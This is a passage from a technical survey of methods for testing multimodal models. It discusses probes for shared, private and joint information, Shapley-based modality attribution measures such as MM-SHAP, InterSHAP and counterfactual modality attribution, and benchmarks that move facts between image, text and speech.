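The result for Cross is especially ambiguous. In this test's training pairs, the texture of the first picture always determines the colour of the second, so the two are shared information during training, and encoding them helps to match pairs. Comparing Cross's two vectors might well reveal whether a new pair follows the mapping, but a linear probe that receives the vectors side by side can't make that comparison. Testing Cross's own similarity score would show whether it had learned the mapping.

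The joint test measures whether the model has already combined the two facts in a way that a linear probe can read. Consistent with this, Dai and colleagues also found that HRIL no longer captured the joint factor when they replaced its attention-based fusion with a single linear layer. A linear layer can only add separate contributions from the two pictures, and a linear probe on top of it has the same limit.

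Dai and colleagues' explanation for HRIL's high score is less certain than the score itself. HRIL adds two terms to a CoMM-like matching objective. The first penalises the model when a single component dominates the products of the two pictures' features, which Dai and colleagues expect to leave room for joint information. The second makes altered versions of an input agree while keeping all dimensions varied, and is meant to help with shared and private information. Matching alone scored 50.0% on the joint test. Adding the first term raised this to 72.4%, adding the second instead raised it to 78.0%, and adding both raised it to 82.3%. The term meant for joint information therefore helped less on its own than the term meant for shared and private information.

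### Rendered scenes with text

Multimodal3DIdent, which Daunhawer and colleagues introduced in 2023, pairs images with text annotations. Each image shows a coloured object in front of a coloured background, lit by a spotlight of another colour. Because a program generates the scenes, researchers can compare a model's vectors with the true factors.

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026) used two measures for this comparison. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned variable with a true factor and averages the correlations, so it is high only if the model gives each factor its own variable. R² is the share of the variation in the true factors that the learned variables can predict.

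| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MCL (matches pairs) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| MultiBio | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| MultiView | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Benhamza and colleagues' method | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The best method leaves half of the variation unexplained. MCL, Daunhawer and colleagues' own pair-matching method, has the lowest R². On a simpler dataset of generated numbers with two modalities, MCL reached only 0.29, compared with 0.96 for Benhamza and colleagues' method. Low scores would be expected if MCL keeps only shared factors, but the scores combine all factors, so they can't be used to tell which ones MCL lost.

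Benhamza and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover every shared and private factor individually. One condition is that for each modality, the dataset includes another that doesn't overlap with it. An image and a text that describe the same scene don't satisfy this condition on their own, so the proof doesn't cover the most common image-text setting.

### Data with a set amount of shared information

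In Trifeature, the amount of shared information follows from the number of shapes, and the pictures are simple. Hashmani, Pettee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information*, developed a way to set this amount to any chosen value in realistic images. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Draw a random number u, the common cause, from a standard normal distribution. Draw separate random noise for each modality.
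2. Build a vector for each modality by adding a multiple of u to every one of its d noise values.
3. Feed each vector into an invertible image generator, trained on photographs of one kind of object.

Let ρ be the weight on u in a modality's vector and σ the weight on its noise. The common cause then supplies the share s = dρ²/(σ² + dρ²) of the variance in the average of that vector's components. The mutual information between the two vectors is

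I(Z₁; Z₂) = −½ ln(1 − s₁s₂)

This gives 0.14 nats if both shares are 0.5, and 0.83 nats if both are 0.9. An invertible generator doesn't change the amount, because running it backwards recovers the vector from the image.

Hashmani and colleagues generated ten datasets, each with 10,000 pairs of small images, one of a car and one of a frog. The true mutual information ranged from 0.03 to 1.39 nats. They tested eight estimators, and all eight gave estimates that rose almost linearly with the true values, with correlations of at least 0.991. But the typical error ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 nats, so some estimators tracked changes well even though their estimates were considerably off. A small image network predicted the common cause more accurately when the images carried more information about it.

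The method controls how much information the two images share, but not what that information means. Nothing visible connects a picture of a car to the picture of a frog it is paired with. Researchers can therefore use the data to test estimators, but not to check whether a model has learned a recognisable concept. Designers can spread the common cause over a whole vector or concentrate it in one component, to test whether some networks detect it more easily in one form. Both modalities in these tests are again images. Text would need a different construction, because it consists of discrete words and the proof relies on continuous invertible maps.

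### DECAT: shared, private and spurious signals

A probe may also succeed because of a shortcut, such as traces in a tissue image of the hospital that produced it. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* introduced DECAT, a procedure that classifies the signal a probe finds as shared between modalities, specific to one modality, spurious, or absent. It can also return "indeterminate".

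The generated data imitate tissue slides and measurements of gene activity, but both modalities are lists of 1,024 numbers. Each list is a linear mixture of a shared factor, a private factor, a nuisance factor that represents differences such as those between hospitals, and noise. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of the factors is positive. The signal is shared when only the shared factor has weight, modality-specific when only one private factor does, and spurious when only the nuisance factor does. The models train without labels, so the researchers can reuse one trained model for many scenarios.

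DECAT calculates five measures and compares each with the values it takes when one shuffles the data:

- whether the two vectors of the same patient are more similar than those of different patients;
- whether a patient's similarity to a typical example is the same from either modality (DECAT reports this but doesn't use it to choose a scenario);
- whether a probe on the model's shared part predicts the label better than a probe on its private part;
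- whether probes trained on two groups of patients rank a third group similarly;
- whether patients' positions along the probe's direction shift between two groups in which the nuisance factor has different strengths.

The study compared four kinds of model. The classical linear method CCA and a CLIP-style model produce one vector per modality. A simplified version of JIVE, which is also linear, and the neural network DisentangledSSL produce separate shared and private parts. The table gives the percentage of cases that DECAT identified correctly when the planted factor accounted for about half or more of the variation behind the label. Some ranges cover two models together.

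| Model | Shared | One modality | Spurious | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 95–98 | 0 | 23–45 | 94–97 |
| CLIP-style | 95–98 | 0 | 58–83 | 94–97 |
| JIVE | 88–96 | 92–96 | 23–45 | 94–97 |
| DisentangledSSL | 37–86 | 22–94 | 58–83 | 94–97 |

JIVE separated shared from private information well, but it had an advantage because the data are linear mixtures. DisentangledSSL's results depended heavily on how strongly its training pushed the shared and private parts apart. When DECAT failed, it usually returned "indeterminate" and almost never mislabelled a signal as shared.

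The zeros for CCA and the CLIP-style model come from DECAT's procedure, which skips the third measure for models without a separate private part and treats any stable signal as shared. The paper's claim that the resulting errors come from the representations themselves seems too strong. If only the tissue factor determines the label, a probe should succeed on the tissue vector and fail on the gene vector. Comparing the two could reveal a private signal even in a CLIP-style model.

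The false "shared" labels also show that these models kept some private information, because DECAT assigns that label only when a probe finds a signal. So matching pairs doesn't always remove private factors as thoroughly as it did on Trifeature.

The test for spurious signals is evaluated under favourable conditions. Only the nuisance factor changes between patient groups, so any instability must be spurious, whereas real groups may also differ in their biology. In the main experiments, the nuisance factor also shifts in exactly the direction that predicts the label. When it shifted in an unrelated direction, DECAT identified only 4–5% of the spurious signals. For CCA and the CLIP-style model, the proportion of spurious signals that DECAT classified as shared rose from 22% to 72%.

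Results on generated data also didn't transfer fully to real data from 8,979 cancer patients. On the generated data, DisentangledSSL revealed private signals best when training only weakly separated the shared and private parts of its representation. On the patient data, strong separation revealed 92–100% of the private signals, while weak separation revealed none. However, the "true" private signals in the patient data came from a JIVE-style decomposition, so they aren't independent ground truth.

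### LatentVerse: splitting an existing representation

In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) split a user's existing representations into shared and private parts. Their tool, LatentVerse, does this with a method called MultiLoReFT. For each part, it then measures how well the vectors form clusters, whether separate dimensions carry separate factors, how concentrated the useful information is, how well probes predict a label, and how much noise the vectors can withstand.

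They tested the split by generating two modalities from six hidden variables: two shared, two private to the first modality and two private to the second. Each pair of variables determined a label with four values. They report that information about the shared label was concentrated in the shared part, and that each private label was easiest to recover from the matching private part. These results support the split, but some private information may still have leaked into the shared part.

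A fourth label sorts the 64 possible combinations of the other three into eight classes. The first modality alone can predict this label better than chance, though not perfectly, whereas Alafrange and colleagues state that neither modality alone can predict it. The first modality determines the shared label and its own private label, which leaves four possible combinations and therefore at most four classes. A predictor using only this modality can be right at least 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common classes. A score somewhat above 12.5% thus wouldn't show that a model had combined the modalities.

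### What a probe can and cannot show

LatentVerse also uses probes of increasing complexity, which shows how much a result can depend on the probe. In one generated dataset with ten labels, a linear probe had 11% accuracy, about chance level. A five-layer network reached 44%, so the information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe could use.

A stronger probe creates the opposite problem, because it may compute something that the model didn't. If a representation stores texture and colour separately, a large enough probe can learn Trifeature's mapping from its own training examples. Its success would show that the representation contains both features, but not that the model had combined them.

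As in the earlier example with h₁ and h₂, neither kind of probe shows that a model uses the information. Most of the models here have no task of their own, so they don't yet produce an answer that the information could affect. Testing for use would require intervening on a model that has a task.

Planted factors help identify where information came from. If a texture in one picture is independent of everything in the other, a probe that recovers it from a fused vector must be using information from the picture that has it. But when both pictures share a factor, such as shape, even a probe with nearly 100% accuracy doesn't show whether the model took it from the first picture, the second or both. Finding out would require giving the model two pictures with different shapes and checking which shape the probe recovers.

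## 2024 to 2026: testing attribution methods where the responsible modality is known

An attribution method is meant to show what a model's answer depends on, whereas a probe shows what a representation contains. Researchers can test an attribution method by training a model on a task where only one modality determines the answer, then checking which modality the method credits. Hasić and colleagues ran this test on two classifiers in August 2026, and three established methods each credited the wrong modality for most inputs on one of them. Many of the methods they compared build on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among players.

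### Shapley values for two players

Let the players be the image and the text, and let the payoff v be the model's score for its answer. One runs the model four times: with both original inputs, with only the original image, with only the original text, and with neither. A replacement stands in for whatever is missing. Suppose the scores are:

| Original inputs kept | Score v |
|---|---|
| None | −2 |
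| Image | 3 |
| Text | −1 |
| Both | 5 |

Together, the image and text raise the score by 7. The image adds 5 if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the text. The text adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the image. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so the image gets 5.5 and the text gets 1.5.

The order matters because image and text interact. The Shapley–Taylor index, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced, reports the interaction separately. For two players, it gives the three terms from the XOR example at the start:

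- image effect = 3 − (−2) = 5
- text effect = −1 − (−2) = 1
- interaction = 5 − 3 − (−1) + (−2) = 1

These also add up to 7. The ordinary Shapley values, 5.5 and 1.5, each include half of the interaction.

As with DIME, the split depends on the scale of the score. If the four scores are log-odds, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.95, 0.27 and 0.99. These give an image effect of 0.83, a text effect of 0.15 and an interaction of −0.11. The interaction changes sign because the image alone already brings the probability close to 1, so adding the text can raise it only slightly.

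### What stands in for a missing input

Three of the four scores depend on the replacements. Suppose a different replacement text lowers the score by 4 with either image. Then v(image) becomes −1 and v(none) becomes −6, and the other two scores don't change. The image effect is still 5 and the interaction is still 1, but the text effect rises from 1 to 5. Image and text now seem equally important, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

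Researchers often justify Shapley values with a proof that no other division meets a few reasonable requirements, such as giving nothing to a player who adds nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the proof applies only once v is chosen, and that researchers choose it in several ways with very different results. Some use one fixed baseline, such as a black image. Others average over randomly chosen replacements, or only over real examples that match the kept inputs.

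Averaging a model's output over the examples that match the kept input can credit an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a always equals b in the two-bit example from earlier, and the model outputs a. For the input (1, 1), keeping only the text leaves the examples with b = 1, which all have a = 1, so v(text) = 1. Since v(image) and v(both) are also 1 and v(none) is ½, image and text each get ¼. The problem is worse with photographs and free text. If no image and no text occurs twice in the dataset, keeping either one leaves only the original example, so the image and the text get equal credit whatever the model computes.

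A fixed baseline causes a different problem, because an input that equals the baseline gets no credit even if the model relies on it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows this in models that predict dementia from brain scans, lab results and other clinical data. Kamalov hid some of these data and measured how much credit went to the hidden part, which can't carry any information about the patient. One model filled the gaps with training averages. When the attribution method also used training averages as its baseline, the hidden data got exactly 0% of the credit. When the baseline came from a sample of real patients, the hidden data got 17.8%. Kamalov notes that the zero holds by construction, because replacing an average with the same average can't change the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*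 (2022) explains that, for the same reason, a baseline of averages gives no credit to the height of a person of average height, even if a linear model relies heavily on height.

### MM-SHAP and its many players

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) treated every word and image patch as a separate player. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, because a model may rely on the image and still answer wrongly. Accuracy also fails when the task is to judge whether an image and a sentence match. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will probably still reject it without the image, so accuracy doesn't change and the image seems irrelevant.

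MM-SHAP blacks out random sets of patches, replaces random sets of words with a mask token, and estimates each part's Shapley value from the changes in the score. An exact calculation for p parts would need 2ᵖ model runs, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 combinations. They also adjust the size of the patches so that image and text have similar numbers of parts, usually with 16 patches per image. The text's share is then

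T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of all words and Φ_I is the same sum for all patches.

MM-SHAP's sum measures something different from the two-player split. Suppose that one image patch raises a score by 3, another lowers it by 3, and a word raises it by 2, with no interactions. Replacing the whole image leaves the score unchanged, so the two-player split gives the image no credit. MM-SHAP adds the absolute values and gives the image 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both figures describe the model correctly, but only the two-player split shows that the answer would be the same without the image.

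Taking absolute values also counts estimation errors as contributions. If 16 irrelevant image patches each get an estimate of plus or minus 0.1, they add 1.6 to the total. A single word that determines the answer and gets a value of 1 would then have a share of only 38%.

Using MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank found that CLIP used image and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and the ALBEF models relied more on the text. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (2025), they extended the method to models that generate text and found text shares of 85–97% for four of them on VQA. The image contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they gave them. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the high text shares come from the models' training and architecture or from cues in the questions.

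They may also come from the measure. MM-SHAP gave a text share of 87% for BakLLaVA, which has LLaVA-1.5's architecture but a different language model. Amit and colleagues reported 59% for LLaVA-1.5 itself on the same dataset, using their information-based score. The two methods define contribution differently, and natural questions can't show whether either figure is accurate.

*MultiSHAP* (2025) goes into even more detail, calculating an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word. InterSHAP instead works at the level of whole modalities.

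### InterSHAP and a model with a known formula

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, first released InterSHAP in December 2024. It measures how much of a model's behaviour comes from interaction. For two modalities, it amounts to

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|effect 1| + |effect 2| + |interaction|)

which is 1/7, or 14%, in the worked example. The score is the probability of the model's chosen class, and the replacements come from randomly drawn training examples. The main version averages each effect over the whole dataset before taking absolute values, so that random errors cancel.

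To test it, Wenderoth and colleagues generated datasets based on XOR. They drew two random bits and used their XOR as the label. They turned each bit into a long vector of random numbers, centred on −0.35 for a 0 and on 0.35 for a 1, and then transformed the vectors with a random matrix for each modality. Each dataset has 20,000 examples, and the two modalities are lists of 110 and 90 numbers, not images and text. The four versions differ in where the bits go:

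- **Synergy:** each modality gets one bit, so neither predicts the label alone.
- **Uniqueness:** one modality gets both bits and the other gets noise.
- **Redundancy:** both modalities get both bits.
- **Random:** neither modality has any relation to the label.

The uniqueness version is a good test because a model still has to combine two bits, but both are in the same modality, so a measure of cross-modal interaction should be zero.

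A network trained on these data might not learn the rule perfectly, which was also a difficulty with DIME's synthetic test. If InterSHAP reported 90% on the synergy data, one couldn't tell whether the method or the network was responsible for the missing 10%. Wenderoth and colleagues solved this by first using the XOR function itself as the model. Its interaction is known exactly, so any deviation must come from the method. They then applied InterSHAP to a trained network:

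| Dataset | XOR function | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Synergy | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Redundancy | not tested | 38.6% |
| Random | not tested | 57.8% |

The method's error is at most 0.3 points on these tasks, so the network's 98.0% probably reflects how the network behaves. The errors are larger for single examples, where they cannot cancel out. The function's results were 1.8% and 96.9% when averaged over individual scores.

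In another check, a network that did not combine the modalities until just before its output layer failed to learn the synergy task, with an F1 score of 49.7%. InterSHAP found only 0.5% interaction in it.

The random dataset shows how InterSHAP differs from EMAP, Hessel and Lee's projection, which measures how much accuracy a model loses without interaction between modalities. The network could do no better than chance on random labels, so EMAP detected almost no interaction. InterSHAP's score of 57.8% may still be right, since a network can combine its inputs in ways that don't help it predict the labels, but there is no known value to compare it with.

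### Why redundant data has no single right answer

In the redundancy dataset, the first modality contains the bits a and b, and the second contains copies, a′ and b′. At least three functions label every example correctly:

| Function | Correct interaction |
|---|---|
| a XOR b | 0% |
| a XOR b′ | 100% |
| The average of (a XOR b) and (a′ XOR b′) | 0% |

The first uses only one modality. The second takes one bit from each, so it needs both. The third uses both but simply adds their contributions. A trained network could compute any of these or a mixture of them, so the data alone can't show whether its 38.6% is right or wrong.

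Wenderoth and colleagues left the XOR function out of this test because it wasn't clear which bits it should take from which modality. But they could have used each of the three functions in turn. Each function determines a correct value even though the data don't, so the test would have shown whether InterSHAP can distinguish models that give the same output on every real example.

InterSHAP was also tested on data from Liang and colleagues' threshold design. It measured only 15.1% interaction in a network trained on the synergy version, which is plausible because synergy doesn't require much interaction of the kind InterSHAP measures.

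### The fall with more modalities

In the synergy setting, the network's InterSHAP value fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest two causes. Their rule for more than two bits gives the label 1 only if exactly one bit is 1, so two 1s determine the label and the remaining bits don't matter. The network also learned the task less well, with F1 scores of 79.2% and 76.4%. They say they can't rule out a fault in InterSHAP.

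Using the rule itself as the model would have separated these explanations, as it did for two modalities. The paper describes the rule in two ways, however. The text requires exactly one 1, while the algorithm that generates the labels chains XOR operations, which gives 1 whenever the number of 1s is odd. Applying the InterSHAP formula to both rules, with fair bits and replacements averaged over all combinations, gives these values:

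| Modalities | Trained network | Exactly one 1 | Odd number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 92% | 75% |
| 4 | 64.1% | 88% | 67% |

If the labels followed the first rule, that rule explains only a small part of the fall to 64.1%. F1 also fell only slightly from three to four modalities, so incomplete learning doesn't obviously explain the rest.

The last column shows a problem with the formula. When the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, knowing any three of the four bits doesn't help predict it, so the whole effect is an interaction and the value should be 100%. InterSHAP counts interactions only between pairs of modalities. It spreads the four-way interaction over the pairs so that they add up to twice the total change, then assigns negative effects to the individual modalities to cancel the excess. Once it takes absolute values, those negative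 effects look like contributions from single modalities.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) had already noted that the terms of the index behind InterSHAP are not guaranteed to add up to the whole, and compared the index with alternatives whose terms are. This does not affect the case of one image and one text, which has only one possible interaction.

### Synthetic Multimodal MNIST

Hasić and colleagues built a test with actual images and text. Their dataset, Synthetic Multimodal MNIST, which was introduced at the start of this report, pairs a coloured digit with a text record containing an independent number. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The dataset has 10,000 examples for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing, with no digit image shared between these sets.

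The image-biased classifier outputs the digit, the text-biased one outputs the number, and the balanced one outputs both. All three are at least 95% accurate. Each classifier consists of the pretrained model Gemma-3-4B and a small network trained on Gemma's vector at the final token. That vector has passed through all the layers in which image and text mix, so unlike the DIME and InterSHAP tests on lists of numbers, this test includes the entanglement that makes attribution hard in practice.

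Because the digit and the number are independent, the dominant modality is known for each of the two biased classifiers, but not its exact share. The text may still slightly affect the image-biased classifier's score and cause some of its errors.

Even the approximate shares are unclear for the balanced classifier, because the interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the classifier judges the digit and the number separately, gives each correct value a probability of 99%, and multiplies the two probabilities. Suppose also that replacing either input lowers the probability of the corresponding value to 1%. On the log-odds scale that Hasić and colleagues use, the image and text effects are then 4.6 each and the interaction is 3.9, which is 30% of the total even though the classifier judges the digit and the number separately. Hasić and colleagues report hit rates only for the two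 biased classifiers.

### Counterfactual modality attribution

The method they wanted to test, counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), uses the two-player split but generates its replacements for each input. It looks for a similar image and text that would make the classifier give a different answer:

1. Two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually reversing a corruption process, propose edits. One redraws parts of the image and the other replaces lines of the text.
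2. The classifier scores the edited pairs, and the search favours those that lower the probability of the original answer.
3. CMA accepts a pair if the answer changes and stays changed after the image model has slightly corrupted and restored the image several times.
4. It keeps the accepted pairs closest to the original, runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited inputs, and calculates the image effect, text effect and interaction from the log-odds of the original answer. If it keeps several pairs, it averages over them.

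CMA needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The edited inputs can also show which pixels or lines matter. For example, if removing a mark in the corner of an image changes the answer, the classifier relied on that mark.

The shares depend on what the search edits. If an accepted pair has a new image but the original text, the classifier gets the same text in all four runs, so the text effect and the interaction are zero even if the classifier uses the text. The classifier also guides how the search proposes and selects text edits, but only how it selects image edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this asymmetry can affect which pairs the search finds.

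### One-sided failures

Hasić and colleagues compared CMA with other methods on 100 inputs for each biased classifier. They repeated each explanation with three random seeds, and the table shows the averages. A hit means the method gave the largest share to the correct modality.

| Method | Image-biased: image share | Image-biased: hits | Text-biased: image share | Text-biased: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
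| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 30.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 26.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the score's sensitivity to it. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by altering parts of the input, and EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient or necessary for the answer.

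On the two classifiers Hasić and colleagues tested, a method that always answered "image" would have a hit rate of 100% on the image-biased one and 0% on the text-biased one, for an average of 50%. Input×Gradient comes close to this, with 94.3% on the image-biased classifier but an average of only 53%. MM-SHAP leans toward text instead and averages 62.5%. Input×Gradient would have looked excellent if only the image-biased classifier had been tested, so a test of modality attribution needs at least two models with opposite correct answers.

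These methods are at least somewhat sensitive to the model, since every method gives the image a larger share for the image-biased classifier than for the text-biased one. For MM-SHAP, the two image shares differ by about 10 points, but both are below 50%, so it usually identifies the text as the responsible modality. Comparing the image shares of two models, using the same method and the same kind of input, may therefore be safer than comparing either model's share with 50%.

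This affects how to read the high text shares that Parcalabescu and Frank found in generative models. In Hasić and colleagues' test, MM-SHAP gave the text 55% of the credit when the classifier could get no useful information from it, and only 65% when the text supplied the whole answer. Both figures are below the 85–97% for models answering questions about photographs. The models and prompts differ, so one can't correct the higher figures by subtracting an offset, but the percentages don't measure how much of the answer came from the text.

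Much of the one-sidedness may come from adding up the scores of many small parts. An image usually has far more input values than a text, so their small, irrelevant contributions can together outweigh those of a few relevant words. InterSHAP and CMA avoid this by replacing a whole modality at once. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines the two approaches by scoring individual tokens, then rescaling the image scores so that the totals for image and text match their exact two-player Shapley values. This preserves the ranking within each modality, but the balance between modalities depends on the replacement used, here a padding token.

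### How hard the target is

A perfect hit rate is less impressive for methods that replace whole modalities. If a classifier ignores the text, replacing the text never changes its score, so the text effect and the interaction are exactly zero, and the image gets all the credit as long as the new image changes the score. CMA looks for replacements that change the answer, so it should nearly always pass. The test is a useful minimum requirement, and several popular methods fail it, but passing it gives little evidence about whether a share of 60% or 80% is accurate.

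On the image-biased classifier, CMA gives 4.9% to the text and 7.3% to the interaction, while InterSHAP gives them 1.8% and 7.0%. Some of this may be real influence from the text and some may be error. To help tell them apart, one could adapt Wenderoth and colleagues' control by giving the same classifier a fixed text, whatever text the attribution method supplies. The correct share for the text would then be exactly zero.

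*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) shows how easy it can be to identify the dominant modality. It compares several attribution scores with two-player Shapley values for video and sound. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a score based on average attention had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Shapley values of each modality, but it still identified the modality with the larger Shapley value for 86% of the words.

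The sample of 100 inputs is enough to show that MM-SHAP's 28% is much worse than 100%, but not to separate methods whose hit rates are close to 100%, since a method with a true hit rate of 97% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. Only the explanation was repeated with three seeds, so it's unclear whether the results would hold for newly trained classifiers or for a model other than Gemma.

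There is also no evidence that CMA's generated replacements identify the modality better than InterSHAP's random ones. With two modalities, both methods calculate the same three terms and differ only in the replacements and the scale of the score. CMA takes 45–71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. Its possible advantage is showing what in the image or text changed the answer.

### Planted shortcuts

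Hasić and colleagues tested that advantage with the planted shortcuts described earlier. The corner marker, which indicated class 0, and the site line were used in separate digit tasks, and each appeared in 2% of the examples. The hospital stamp, which indicated an abnormal result, appeared in 6% of 2,182 chest X-ray studies from the OpenI collection.

CMA doesn't need to know what the shortcut looks like. It calculates the three effects for a set of reference inputs and flags a new input if its effects are unusual. The shortcuts changed the average shares considerably:

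| Task and shortcut | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 39.6% | 41.2% | 19.2% |
| Digits, corner marker | 74.9% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| Digits, site line | 8.0% | 72.9% | 19.1% |
| X-rays, none | 18.8% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| X-rays, hospital stamp | 77.7% | 15.7% | 6.6% |

At the threshold meant to flag the most unusual 10% of inputs, CMA caught all the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. Hasić and colleagues also calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random shortcut case as more unusual than a random clean one. CMA scored 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays. InterSHAP scored almost the same, with 0.985 and 1.000, while MM-SHAP scored 0.438 and 0.360, worse than random ordering.

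These results come from very few cases, with only 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray inputs per group before the researchers removed those where the classifier hadn't followed the shortcut. Even if the real false-alarm rate were 25%, 10 independent X-ray cases would produce no false alarms about 6% of the time.

The design also made the shortcuts easier to detect. The clean X-ray classifier relied mostly on the report, so a shortcut in the image produced a large shift. A misleading phrase in the report might have left the shares almost unchanged, but Hasić and colleagues didn't test a text shortcut on X-rays. It also helped that the shortcuts were rare. CMA measures how far an input is from its 25th nearest neighbour among the reference inputs, which included only four examples of each shortcut. If 30 reference inputs had contained the hospital stamp, their 25 nearest neighbours could all have had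 it too, making the stamp look normal. Hasić and colleagues note that common shortcuts may go undetected.

CMA located two of the shortcuts, the corner marker and the hospital stamp, much more accurately than the other methods. The score is the overlap between the true and predicted regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. CMA scored 0.97 for the marker and 0.84 for the stamp, while the next best method, MultiViz, scored 0.56 and 0.15. CMA and EAGLE both scored 1.00 for the site line. InterSHAP doesn't locate anything within a modality. In one example, the classifier answered 0 for a marked picture of a 7. Removing the marker changed the answer to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0.

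A small mark that determines the answer by itself is an unusually clear target. In *TIB*, Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) tested nine attribution methods on RefCOCO photographs, which are paired with phrases that refer to particular objects. On the same measure, the best method scored 0.16 with matching captions and 0.12 when they altered the captions to create one kind of mismatch. The others scored lower. Part of the difference from Hasić and colleagues' results may come from the ground truth. Hasić and colleagues checked that the classifier followed the planted mark, but RefCOCO marks the region a person would use, and the model may have used something else.

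### Dermatology cases and corrupted inputs

Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has an image, a description and five possible answers. They divided the cases by the length of the description:

| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
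| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

They conclude that CMA correctly measured a shift from image to text as the text supplied more information. The shift is in the expected direction, but the correct shares for these cases are unknown. The correlation between text share and text length was 0.36, so length leaves most of the variation in text share unexplained. Cases with long descriptions may also differ in other ways, such as having less distinctive images, and a longer text gives the search more lines to edit. A stronger test would shorten a case's description step by step while keeping its image fixed.

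In a final experiment, Hasić and colleagues gradually corrupted one modality in the balanced digit task and the X-ray task, by replacing pixels with the background value or hiding words from the model. The corrupted modality's share fell towards zero and the intact one's rose towards 100%. The researchers point out that the endpoint follows from the calculation. Once every pixel has the background value, the image and its edited version are identical, so swapping them can't change the score. Kamalov's missing data got exactly zero credit for the same reason.

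The points in between are not fixed in this way, but they are also weak evidence. Corruption makes the original and edited images more alike, so the image effect would tend to shrink even if CMA measured its size badly. The shares also don't measure whether the remaining evidence is informative. A classifier given a blank image and an uninformative report could still get a text share of 100%, as long as editing the report changed its score.

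## 2025 to 2026: moving the same facts between image and text in multimodal language models

Hasić and colleagues knew which modality their classifiers had to use because only that modality held the answer. A similar design tests existing multimodal language models. Researchers keep the question and the correct answer fixed, move the facts from text to an image or back, and measure what changes. CLEVR didn't allow this because its images always held the facts. The design tests whether a model can use a fact equally well in either modality, but it doesn't measure how much each modality contributed to an answer.

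### Six ways to distribute the facts

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) built such a test from short logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a few facts, a few rules and a question with four options. A fact such as "Bob is curious" can appear as a sentence, as synthetic speech or as a simple diagram that links a name to an attribute. The rules and the question are always text, so the model must combine an image with text even when all the facts are in a diagram.

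The puzzles follow six patterns:

| Pattern | What text, image and speech carry |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same fact |
| Alternative | Three different facts, each sufficient for the answer |
| Entailment | Three facts from one chain of reasoning |
| Independence | One useful fact, with distractors in the other two modalities |
| Contradictory | Three facts that lead to three different options |
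| Complementary | Three facts that are all necessary |

In one independence puzzle, the rules are that friendly people are purple, blue people are tasty, red people are clean, and anyone smart or sleepy is curious. Erin is friendly in the diagram, Dan is sleepy in the text, and Erin is spiky in the speech. The options are that Erin is curious, purple, tasty or clean. The correct answer is purple, which follows from the rules and the diagram alone. "Curious" is a trap, because the text describes Dan as sleepy, not Erin.

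In a complementary puzzle, the three modalities separately state that Erin is friendly, purple and red. The rules are:

- friendly, purple and red people are clean;
- purple and red people who aren't friendly are soft;
- friendly and purple people who aren't red are big;
- friendly and red people who aren't purple are scary.

The answer is "clean", and only someone with all three facts can be sure of it.

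### Accuracy by pattern

Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters: Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal. Each condition had 1,000 puzzles, and guessing would score 25%. The table gives average accuracies in percent. The single-modality conditions contain one decisive fact for the first three patterns and all the facts for the last two.

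| Pattern | Text only | Image only | Speech only | Facts in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
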